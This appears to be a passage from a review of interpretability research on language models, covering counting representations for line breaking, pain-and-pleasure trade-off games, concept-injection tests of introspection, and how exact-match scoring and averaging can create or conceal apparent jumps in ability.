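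The share of variation along one direction can be misleading too. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) measured how three models represent the depth of nested brackets, from 0 to 10. One direction captured more than 90% of the variation among the average representations for each depth, which they interpret as a one-dimensional manifold. But in Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 pointed in a distinct direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Two clusters, one for "outside brackets" and one for "inside", would also put nearly all the variation along one direction. Bassi and Tomar caution that averages can lie near a curve even when individual tokens don't.

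### Attempts to reproduce the result

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't inspect its activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered the count at each model's best layer and how often the models predicted a line break where one belonged.

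| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variation among averages in three directions | Line breaks predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% across the family |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | Not stated |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | 64–75% across the family |

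The general pattern held. In the models with good probes, the averages followed an ordered curve, and sparse features in Llama and Gemma-2 each responded to part of the range of counts and together covered it. But the probes were all less accurate than in Haiku, and the best layer was never one of the first two. Three directions captured nearly all the variation in the stronger models, whereas it took six to capture 95% of the variation in Haiku's curve. Size alone didn't explain which models succeeded, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20% of line breaks and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%.

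The Gemma 3 models placed line breaks fairly well, but the probe on the 4-billion-parameter version worked poorly. That model may represent the count in a way a linear probe can't easily read, or it may use a different quantity, such as the remaining space.

In Llama and Qwen, the averages made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character line width. T-Tech tested only that width, so the match could reflect how the models count or the range of counts in the analysis. The evidence from the probes and curves is also only correlational.

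In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the clearest count in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 5, where three directions captured 96.8% of the variation among the averages. The model appears to use these directions, because removing them sharply increased its errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. Individual tokens were noisier than the averages, and an ideal helix explained 69% of their variation.

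They then trained the model to move its layer-5 states closer to the helix, without training it on the correct outputs. Its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The original model needs those coordinates to break lines well, but most of the improvement must have come from other changes caused by the training.

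*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a related mechanism in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on a different task. The researchers asked the model to write sentences with a set number of words and found three attention heads whose combined output rose smoothly as the end approached, rather than jumping at the last word. When the model continued random strings of a fixed length, the same heads compared position and target length using aligned curves like Haiku's. This is another case of a gradual internal signal preceding an abrupt stop, but it isn't a fully independent replication because two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

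Not every ordered quantity produces such a curve. Bassi and Tomar could partly predict a number's order of magnitude from hidden states in Gemma-2 and Qwen3, but the average hidden states for successive orders of magnitude didn't form a clear ordered path.

### A quantity with a known scale

Line breaking is common in training data, and Haiku does it well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be why the mechanism was so clear. They left parts of it unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty about the count, and what it does when the next word consists of several tokens.

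The researchers could also measure the quantity they were looking for independently of the model, by counting the characters before every token, and compare the counts with the hidden states. Their first attempts still failed because they trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They made progress only after sparse features showed that the model represents the two separately.

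Many categories have no such measure. Whether a model calls water "hot" may depend on both its temperature and what the water is for, and while a thermometer measures the temperature, no instrument measures the correct combination of the two. A researcher who probes for temperature alone could find an uneven or scattered layout and mistake it for categories, when the model is using a smooth quantity that nobody has measured.

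## Switch points in choices and thresholds in self-reports

Researchers can't directly measure how much a threat of pain influences a language model's choices, so some have tried to infer it from the boundary where the model switches from one option to another. Others have inferred a kind of self-knowledge from a similar boundary, the point where a model starts answering "yes" to a question about its own activations.

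### Points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine language models play a one-move game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told that the goal is to maximise points. The prompt adds that picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", ranked from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. In a second version, picking 2 brings pleasure. Two more versions replace the numbers with eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and "exhilarating" for pleasure. Each model answered 50 times at every intensity, with a sampling temperature of 1. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

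The design comes from research on animals. In a hermit crab study that Keeling and colleagues describe, crabs abandoned poor shells at an average shock of 15 volts and good shells at 17.7 volts. This suggests that the crabs weigh shocks and shells on a common scale. In people, pain and pleasure seem to provide such a scale.

The table shows how often, out of 50 runs, two of the models picked 3 despite the pain.

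| Stated pain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 44 | 32 | 34 |

Keeling and colleagues found the switch points by fitting a logistic curve to the probability of picking 3. Its slope was −2.79 for Claude and −0.86 for Llama. With Claude's slope, the chance of picking 3 falls from 80% to 20% in one step of the scale, while the same fall takes just over three steps with Llama's. The counts and slopes together put Claude's switch point at about 2.9. Llama's would be at about 10.4, just past the top of the scale (the worst pain imaginable), so Llama became less willing to accept pain but never switched.

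Each intensity had only one prompt, so the 50 runs mostly gave a precise estimate of a single probability. Any logistic output can have a steep slope even when the value inside the model is finely graded, so Claude's sharper boundary isn't evidence of a more categorical representation.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models have "granular representations of the motivational force of pain and pleasure". They leave open whether these representations motivate the models or only help them imitate people. They think the results make the models a priority for investigation, but not candidates for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

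### A rule that needs no weighing

The prompt gives the pain's intensity as a number, so a model could follow a rule such as "avoid 3 if the pain is above 5". This rule would produce a switch point just above 5, and the model could apply it by comparing two numerals, without any representation of how bad the pain is.

Changing the points would separate the two accounts. Suppose a model weighs the extra points for picking 3, written Δ, against a pain of x:

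ℓ(3) − ℓ(2) = aΔ − bx

The switch point is then aΔ/b. In the original game Δ is 1, so doubling it would move Claude's switch point from about 2.9 to nearly 6. If Claude followed a fixed rule about pain, the switch point would not move. The hermit crab study allowed a similar comparison because the crabs had shells of different quality. Keeling and colleagues varied the pain but kept the points fixed, so their study lacks the comparison that favours weighing in the animal evidence. Another useful control would replace the pain with something neutral, such as "a blue light ranked 7 on a scale of 0–10", to test whether the model switches in response to the number alone.

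Some of the results fit poorly with a single scale of badness. GPT-4o accepted a pain of 1 or 2 out of 10 in 98 of 100 runs, but avoided "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50. Cohere's Command R+ almost always avoided "extremely intense" pain but almost always accepted "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged some of the phrases. They also argue that a model may have separate pockets of representation, and that different prompts reach different ones. Both explanations are plausible, but if inconsistent switch points don't count against a graded representation of motivational force, consistent ones are at most weak evidence for it.

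### Inside a model that never accepts pain

Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every intensity, so its curve was flat. Keeling and colleagues suggest that such a model might still represent intensity in a graded way, with safety training overriding it. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked inside a model that behaves similarly, Google's Gemma-2-9B. It picked 3 in 0 of 498 valid runs with numbered pain and in 2 of 399 with described pain. It chose numbered pleasure in 98% of runs and described pleasure in 1 of 400. Gemma therefore had no switch point in any version of the game.

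Bianco and Shiller trained probes on the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. The probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first two layers onwards, which is unsurprising, because one set contains the word "pain" and the other contains "pleasure". For comparison, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those two words are enough to tell the prompts apart, so it should have scored 1, and the low score is probably due to how they fitted the classifier.

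At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probes on the ordinary hidden state explained at most 65% of the variation in numbered pain intensity and 64% in numbered pleasure intensity. Probes on the attention output explained 80% for pain at layer 15 and 83% for pleasure at layer 10. When Bianco and Shiller also searched the four tokens before the last, the best scores rose to 81% and 87%. For the described intensities, the probes' rankings correlated with the intended order at up to 0.83 for pain and 0.86 for pleasure.

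However, they scored the probes on the same prompts they had trained them on, and the game has only ten numbered intensities each for pain and pleasure. As with Cacioli's perfect fit to 26 numbers, good scores on so few values may not carry over to new prompts. The results therefore only suggest that graded information about intensity reaches the place where Gemma makes its choice, even though that choice is nearly the same at every intensity.

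Bianco and Shiller then tried to change the choice. They subtracted the average activations for pain prompts from those for pleasure prompts and scaled the result to length 1. They shifted the hidden state by up to 200 times this vector, in either direction, and measured the logit of 2 minus the logit of 3, which was 1.25 with no shift.

| Intervention at the last token | Layer | Change in the logit difference |
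| --- | --- | --- |
| Push of 200 towards pleasure, or towards pain | 13 | −0.69, or +0.56 |
| The same | 14 | +1.19, or −1.03 |
| The same | 15 | +0.94, or −1.56 |
| Replace the state with the average for pleasure or pain | 15 | 0 |
| Remove the pain–pleasure component | 15 | −0.13 |
| Push of 200 along the readout's own direction for 2 over 3, or against it | 15 | +49.8, or −59.2 |

Pushing the output of attention at layer 14 had the largest effects, changing the difference by up to +2.00 or −2.19. When Bianco and Shiller swapped the activations of all 16 attention heads at that layer, this produced a gap of only 0.19 between pleasure and pain, and none of the four heads they swapped individually produced more than 0.06. They conclude that many components share the effect.

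Bianco and Shiller interpret the effects of the pushes as evidence that pain and pleasure have limited causal control over the choice. But small pushes did almost nothing, and the effects reversed at layer 13. The comparison with the readout's own direction shows that the method works, but they report no pushes of the same size in random directions.

A confound in the prompts may matter more. The pain clause always mentions option 3 and the pleasure clause always mentions option 2, so the direction between them also contains the difference between "3" and "2". At layers 14 and 15, pushing towards pain made 3 more likely, although 3 is the painful option and Gemma almost never picks it when the prompt threatens pain. This is the opposite of avoidance, but we would expect it if the push also promoted the digit "3". Attaching the pain to option 2 in half of the prompts would test this.

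The study still provides evidence that no switch point could, because it examines a model whose choices don't show whether it tracks intensity. But it didn't test whether Gemma uses the intensity, because every intervention pushed the model between pain and pleasure, and none changed mild pain into severe pain. A stronger test would use an open model that does switch. A researcher could replace the model's internal state for a pain of 2 with its state for a pain of 9, see whether the choice changes, and repeat the test with different numbers of points.

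### Asking a model about an injected concept

Self-reports raise a similar problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models can report changes to their own activations, using a method called concept injection. The researcher records the activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words to get a vector for "bread". The researcher then multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden states at one layer while the model answers a question. In that question, the researcher explains that "thoughts" can be injected into the model and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

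A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

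Success depended on the strength of the injection. After weak injections the model usually denied that anything had happened, and after very strong ones it often wrote garbled text or talked only about the concept. Lindsey notes that the weak injections may have been below a threshold, but the model failed to report some concepts at strengths that were enough for it to report others.

Lindsey also checked whether injection just makes "yes" more likely in general. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no". The wording of the question about the model itself did matter. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. Lindsey concludes that the models have some functional awareness of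 their internal states but calls it highly unreliable.

### The same shift for every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a much more general bias in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected concepts into the tokens of one sentence and asked the model, YES or NO, whether it detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the YES logit was 3.96 below the NO logit, so they subtracted this lean before scoring the answers. For injections at the first layer, adjusted detection rose from 59.5% at strength 1 to 94.1% at strength 2 and 97.3% at strength 5. A graph of these scores would seem to show a detection threshold between strengths 1 and 2.

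They then made the same injections but asked unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the first layer and strength 5, the injection moved the logits towards YES by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. They were also nearly equal in size, differing by 0.01 on average with a spread of 0.03. This is better evidence than the correlation, which would be just as high if injection moved the logits twice as far on the detection question as on the others.

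The adjustment also obscures how the model would answer. NO was still ahead on average after the strongest injection (−3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77). The apparent threshold came from a general shift towards YES and a scoring rule that counted any corrected difference above zero as a detection.

Lindsey's control might have missed a shared bias of this kind, because it counted answers instead of measuring logits. If injection raised the logit of "yes" by 4 on every question, a 1% chance of "yes" would rise to 35%, but a 0.01% chance would rise to only 0.5%. The bias would seem to affect only the questions that started at 1%. A bias towards "yes" can't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, but the injected vector might, since it makes the model more likely to talk about that concept anyway.

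### Which sentence has the stronger injection?

Hahami and colleagues next used a task in which a bias towards answering YES can't raise the score. They injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injection. They also swapped the strengths, so a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. With injections at layer 3, the model was correct 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for 2 and 6, compared with 50% by chance. It did worse when the strengths were closer together, at 3 and 5. In another task, it identified which of ten sentences contained an injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

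The yes/no question was misleading for this model because the apparent threshold it produced reflected answer bias. The comparison showed that the model was sensitive to the strength of the injection. Speech researchers measure discrimination separately from labelling for the same reason.

Hahami and colleagues interpret the advantage for larger differences as graded sensitivity. A single bit for each sentence could also produce it, however. Suppose an injection either sets off an internal alarm or doesn't, with probability p₁ for the stronger injection and p₂ for the weaker one. If the model picks the sentence with the alarm, and guesses when both or neither have one, then

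P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5(p₁ − p₂)

Alarm rates of 90% and 24% would give the observed 83%. Comparing consecutive pairs, such as 2 and 6, 6 and 10, and 10 and 14, could rule out this explanation. The alarm rate can rise by at most 100 percentage points over the whole range, so the scores for the three pairs can't exceed chance by more than 50 points in total. Three scores of 73% would rule it out, because they exceed chance by a total of 69 points.

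The comparison may also be biased, because the model might name whichever sentence receives the most attention, whatever the question. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The counterpart of the underwater question would be to ask something like "Which sentence is the most cheerful?" after the same injections.

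Both abilities depended on early injection. For injections at layers 15 to 30, strength comparisons were no better than chance. Hahami and colleagues found that later layers assemble the answer gradually. In a version with five sentences, they applied the model's final readout to each layer's hidden states (the logit lens). The correct sentence ranked first 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20. After a late injection, too few layers remain to assemble the answer.

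### Detection beyond a lean towards "yes"

In later studies, larger models detected injections in a way that a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-authored. If injection worked only by pushing the activations along one direction that favours "yes", the opposite push should favour "no". They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, and injected the difference between the two concepts in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

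Macar and colleagues then traced how the answer forms. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger. These suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers, which promote the default answer "No". The gates are most active when nothing is injected and weaken as the injection gets stronger in either direction. When the researchers restored the main gates to the levels they have when nothing is injected, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

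So in this model, a yes-or-no answer comes from graded signals, and the model can answer "No" even when those signals have changed substantially. The main gate weakened even for concepts that the model never reported, though less than for the others. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports similar evidence from applying the logit lens to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, before the last layers suppressed it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same late suppression in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

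The point where a model switches from "No" to "Yes" can also move without any change in sensitivity. Macar and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusals from Gemma's activations. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A lower cutoff for answering "Yes" could account for the whole rise in detection. If the original false-report rate was really 0.1%, which would often look like zero in a few hundred trials, then under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) would have been 1.85 before the change and 1.81 after it.

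Training also affects these reports. Before any chat training, the same model reported an injection about as often when there was none (42%) as when there was one (40–42%). Another model, whose developers released each stage of training, first distinguished the two cases reliably after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Bias hasn't disappeared in the larger models. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions that resembled the detection question but should always get a "no". At many layers, injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this didn't happen, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real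 detection question, so some detection remains after accounting for bias. But the controls show that simple factual questions are too easy a test for bias.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection changed the chance of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on these questions, compared with less than 0.2 points on plain factual ones. This fits the logit arithmetic, which predicts a larger change when a model starts out less certain.

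### Does detection carry the concept's content?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They tested 821 concepts. At its best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever concept had been injected. In their account, correct names come from the injected vector itself, which gradually steers the model towards talking about the concept.

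Three further results support this. Putting the concept word into the model's earlier reply improved naming more than detection. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed detection, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, after up to 43 words on average.

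Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that a model retains information about which concept was injected. They injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say "death" wouldn't help the model choose the right number. With the most favourable prompt, the logit lens near the end of the network recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. It identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

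This shows that content survives in the hidden states and can influence an answer, but not that the detection process uses it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also recovered the most information with prompts under which the model detected injections no better than chance.

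The circuit in Gemma 3 suggests how both sides could be right. Some evidence carriers respond to particular kinds of concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts, and all of them act on a common set of gates. The early signals would then carry information about the concept, but most of it would be missing from the signal that decides between "yes" and "no". Consistent with this, restoring the gates cut detection by about three quarters, but when the researchers supplied the "yes", the model's ability to name the concept fell only from 58% to 46%.

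The signal may not be specific to injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which models that reported injections couldn't reliably tell them from matched changes to their input text. The graded quantity behind the answer could then be something like general unusualness, which the model describes as an injected thought because the question is about injected thoughts.

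## How scoring and averaging create or hide jumps

When Llama 3.1 8B reported injected concepts, part of its apparent detection threshold came from the researchers' scoring rule. Scoring happens after the model has answered, so a jump that scoring creates is not evidence about hidden states. Averaging over many prompts or models can instead turn a set of sharp jumps into a smooth curve.

### Exact-match scoring

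Exact-match scoring gives an answer one point if every token is correct and zero otherwise. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance of a perfect answer is q²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

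When accuracy per token rises by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, the exact-match score becomes almost seven times as high. A small test exaggerates the contrast. A model with 0.80 accuracy per token has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 questions, so it may seem to lack the ability.

Exact-match scoring can make a gradual decline look like a sharp boundary. Suppose a model transcribes a 20-token sentence from a photograph that gets blurrier in small steps. If accuracy per token falls from 99% to 90% over a few of those steps, the exact-match score drops from 82% to 12%.

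The best-known dispute about this effect concerned model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of the reported jumps came from the choice of score. They argued that q rises smoothly as models grow, and that the exact-match score is q raised to the power of the answer's length.

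"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need correcting. Under this score, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scores: exact match, or a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the correct option is the most probable one and none otherwise. Like greedy decoding, that multiple-choice score discards how probable each option was and keeps only which one ranked first.

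Scoring an answer as correct only when every digit is right can make gradual improvement look like a jump. In some older results on three-digit addition, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these scores, which is 22%, 43% and 93%. Little of the jump remains, because the rise from 43% to 93% is spread over almost four doublings in size, while the rise from 22% to 43% is spread over only about one.

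Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent. If all 20 tokens in an answer were always right or wrong together, the exact-match score would equal the per-token accuracy, and the scoring wouldn't make the curve any steeper. Real answers fall between this case and full independence.

Each point on both sides' graphs is a different model answering the same questions. Neither side was asking how a single model responds as its input gradually changes, so a jump or a smooth curve on these graphs doesn't show whether any of the models represents inputs in categories.

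### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticise the use of edit distance to score arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 needs only one digit changed, but it is wrong by 7,000. A smooth improvement in edit distance may therefore be weak evidence of better arithmetic.

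In some experiments, jumps persisted under continuous scores. In 2024, Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured the probability the models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice tests. Performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, then rose. In 2025, Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and the transition was still visible in the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

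The most informative evidence comes from training the same network many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They were trained on examples of length up to 35 and tested on length 40. At many sizes, some networks scored well, others scored badly, and few scored in between.

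Exact match could have caused this split, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score. They took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over the test. The networks still formed two groups. However, this score is still far from linear, since one bad token determines an answer's whole score. A second experiment deals with that objection better because it used the ordinary loss.

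In that experiment, researchers replaced the last attention layer and the readout of a small Qwen model with random weights and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the retrained models scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, and at higher shares all 80 scored around or above 25%. At 10%, the distribution of the models' losses on the questions also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while the distribution of their general training losses had only one. With four options, guessing scores about 25%. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, a fairly simple ability that a model either has or lacks.

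Zhao and colleagues argue that the jumps are real for individual networks but that the chance of a jump changes gradually with size. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain width, while the average score rose more smoothly. The share of successful networks also rose gradually, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers, where success first became possible. A researcher who trains one network per size might see a jump or a gradual rise, depending on the random seeds.

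### A sudden change that builds a continuum

A network's performance can also jump during training when it acquires a graded representation. Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. Its performance improved suddenly, and at the same time its hidden states became arranged along a line in order of the number of characters so far. This arrangement is similar to, but simpler than, the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

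At different points in training, Chaudhari removed the directions that carried the character count. Early on, this had no effect. As the ordered line took shape, removing the same directions increasingly harmed the model's predictions of line breaks, so the network was relying more on the count.

The timing resembles an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat except for a downward slope in a few directions. Training is slow there and speeds up as the weights move down the slope. Consistent with this, Chaudhari found that the attention weights changed along only a few directions during the transition, and that starting with smaller weights delayed it. This explanation doesn't require the network to learn anything discrete.

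When the line width is fixed, the remaining space is the width minus the count, so the two carry the same information. The experiment therefore can't show which one the network uses, though both are graded.

Behaviour can also jump after a long period of gradual internal change. Some small networks trained on modular addition (adding on a clock face) memorise their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones. This delay is called grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuit for the general solution grows steadily while test accuracy is still low. Accuracy rises sharply once that circuit dominates and the network loses what it memorised. So an abrupt change during training is compatible with a gradual mechanism, a continuous representation, or both.

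### Steps that average into a smooth curve

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether water at different temperatures is "cold" or "hot", using 100 different wordings. With each wording, the model switches completely from "cold" to "hot" at one temperature, but the switch points are normally distributed around 25 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C.

| Share of "hot" answers | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C | 35 °C |
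| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording that switches at 18 °C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wording that switches at 31 °C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all 100 wordings | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The average curve is smooth and matches none of the 100 individual curves. Its height at each temperature is the share of wordings that have already switched. It rises by at most 8 percentage points per degree, while each individual curve rises by 100 points at once.

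The same average would result if every wording gave "hot" 16% of the time at 20 °C, 50% at 25 °C and so on. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by sampling each wording repeatedly at 20 °C or, better, by using the logits. If the individual curves are steps, about 16 of the 100 wordings will always produce "hot" and the rest never will. If they are gradual, every wording will produce a mixture. Greedy decoding can't show the difference because it turns every individual curve into a step.

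Another option is to align the curves at their switch points before averaging, which keeps true steps sharp. But if the researcher takes the largest rise in each noisy curve as its switch point, aligning the curves produces a jump in the average even when there is none. It is safer to find the switch points in one half of the data and use them to align and average the other half.

If a hundred prompt wordings each produce a sharp step, but at different temperatures, the steps are not evidence of a hot/cold category inside the model. When the temperature comes first in the prompt, as in the earlier test with many cutoffs, the hidden states at the temperature must distinguish 18 °C from 19 °C to produce the step for some wordings, and 31 °C from 32 °C for others. The spread of steps that blurs the average therefore suggests that the model represents temperature as a graded value.

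Averages over networks have the same weakness. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that separated the rules. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule for English and scored 100%, while some learned the other rule and scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would have matched that of the three-layer networks, which applied neither rule consistently.

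Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that covered thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transitions with size on any of twelve tests. This is good evidence that ability rises gradually with size across the population of models, but much weaker evidence about any one family, because families that jump at different sizes would also average into a gradual curve.

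Plotting the whole distribution of results helps, but the number of peaks can depend on the scale. Suppose the logit difference between "hot" and "cold" follows a bell curve across prompts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. After conversion to probabilities, 23% of the prompts lie below 0.1 and 23% above 0.9, with only 11% between 0.4 and 0.6. A histogram of the probabilities would have two peaks even though the logit differences have only one. Zhao and colleagues' groups are more convincing because they appear in both accuracy and loss.

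### Discrete states and graded strength in memory

Memory researchers have spent decades on a version of this problem. In a recognition test, people study a list of words and then judge whether each word in a new list is old or new. Calling a studied word "old" is a hit, and calling a new word "old" is a false alarm. In a simple discrete-state model, people detect a studied word with probability D. Otherwise they guess "old" with probability g, as they do for every new word:

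hits = D + (1 − D)g

false alarms = g

If states are discrete, plotting hits against false alarms as g rises gives a straight line. Experiments usually find a curve instead, which seemed to be evidence for graded strength.

But most of these experiments get several points from one test by asking people how confident they are. *On the Form of ROCs Constructed From Confidence Ratings* (2002) shows that discrete-state models can then predict either a line or a curve, depending on how people use the rating scale. For example, let D be 0.6, and suppose people who guess answer "surely old" 5% of the time, "probably old" 15%, "maybe old" 30% and "new" 50%. The table compares two groups of people. When they detect a word, people in the first group always say "surely old", while people in the second say it 60% of the time, "probably old" 30% and "maybe old" 10%.

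| Answers counted as "old" | False alarms | Hits, if detected words always get "surely old" | Hits, if detected words get varied ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Surely" only | 5% | 62% | 38% |
| "Surely" or "probably" | 20% | 68% | 62% |
| All three | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Every answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third column forms a straight line, rising 0.4 points for each extra point of false alarms. The last column forms a curve, rising by 1.6, then 0.6, then 0.4, even though memory has the same two states in both.

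*Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution* (Morey, Pratte and Rouder, 2008) shows that pooling data over people or words undermines conclusions about curvature in a rescaled version of this plot. Averaging can also bend the ordinary plot. For example, two people might follow the discrete-state model exactly, one with D = 0.8 and the other with D = 0.2. If neither ever guesses "old", they average 0% false alarms and 50% hits. If both always guess "old", they average 100% false alarms and 100% hits. If the person with the poorer memory always guesses "old" and the other never does, they average 50% false alarms and 90% hits. A straight line would give 75% hits there, so the average is bent even though each person's own line is straight.

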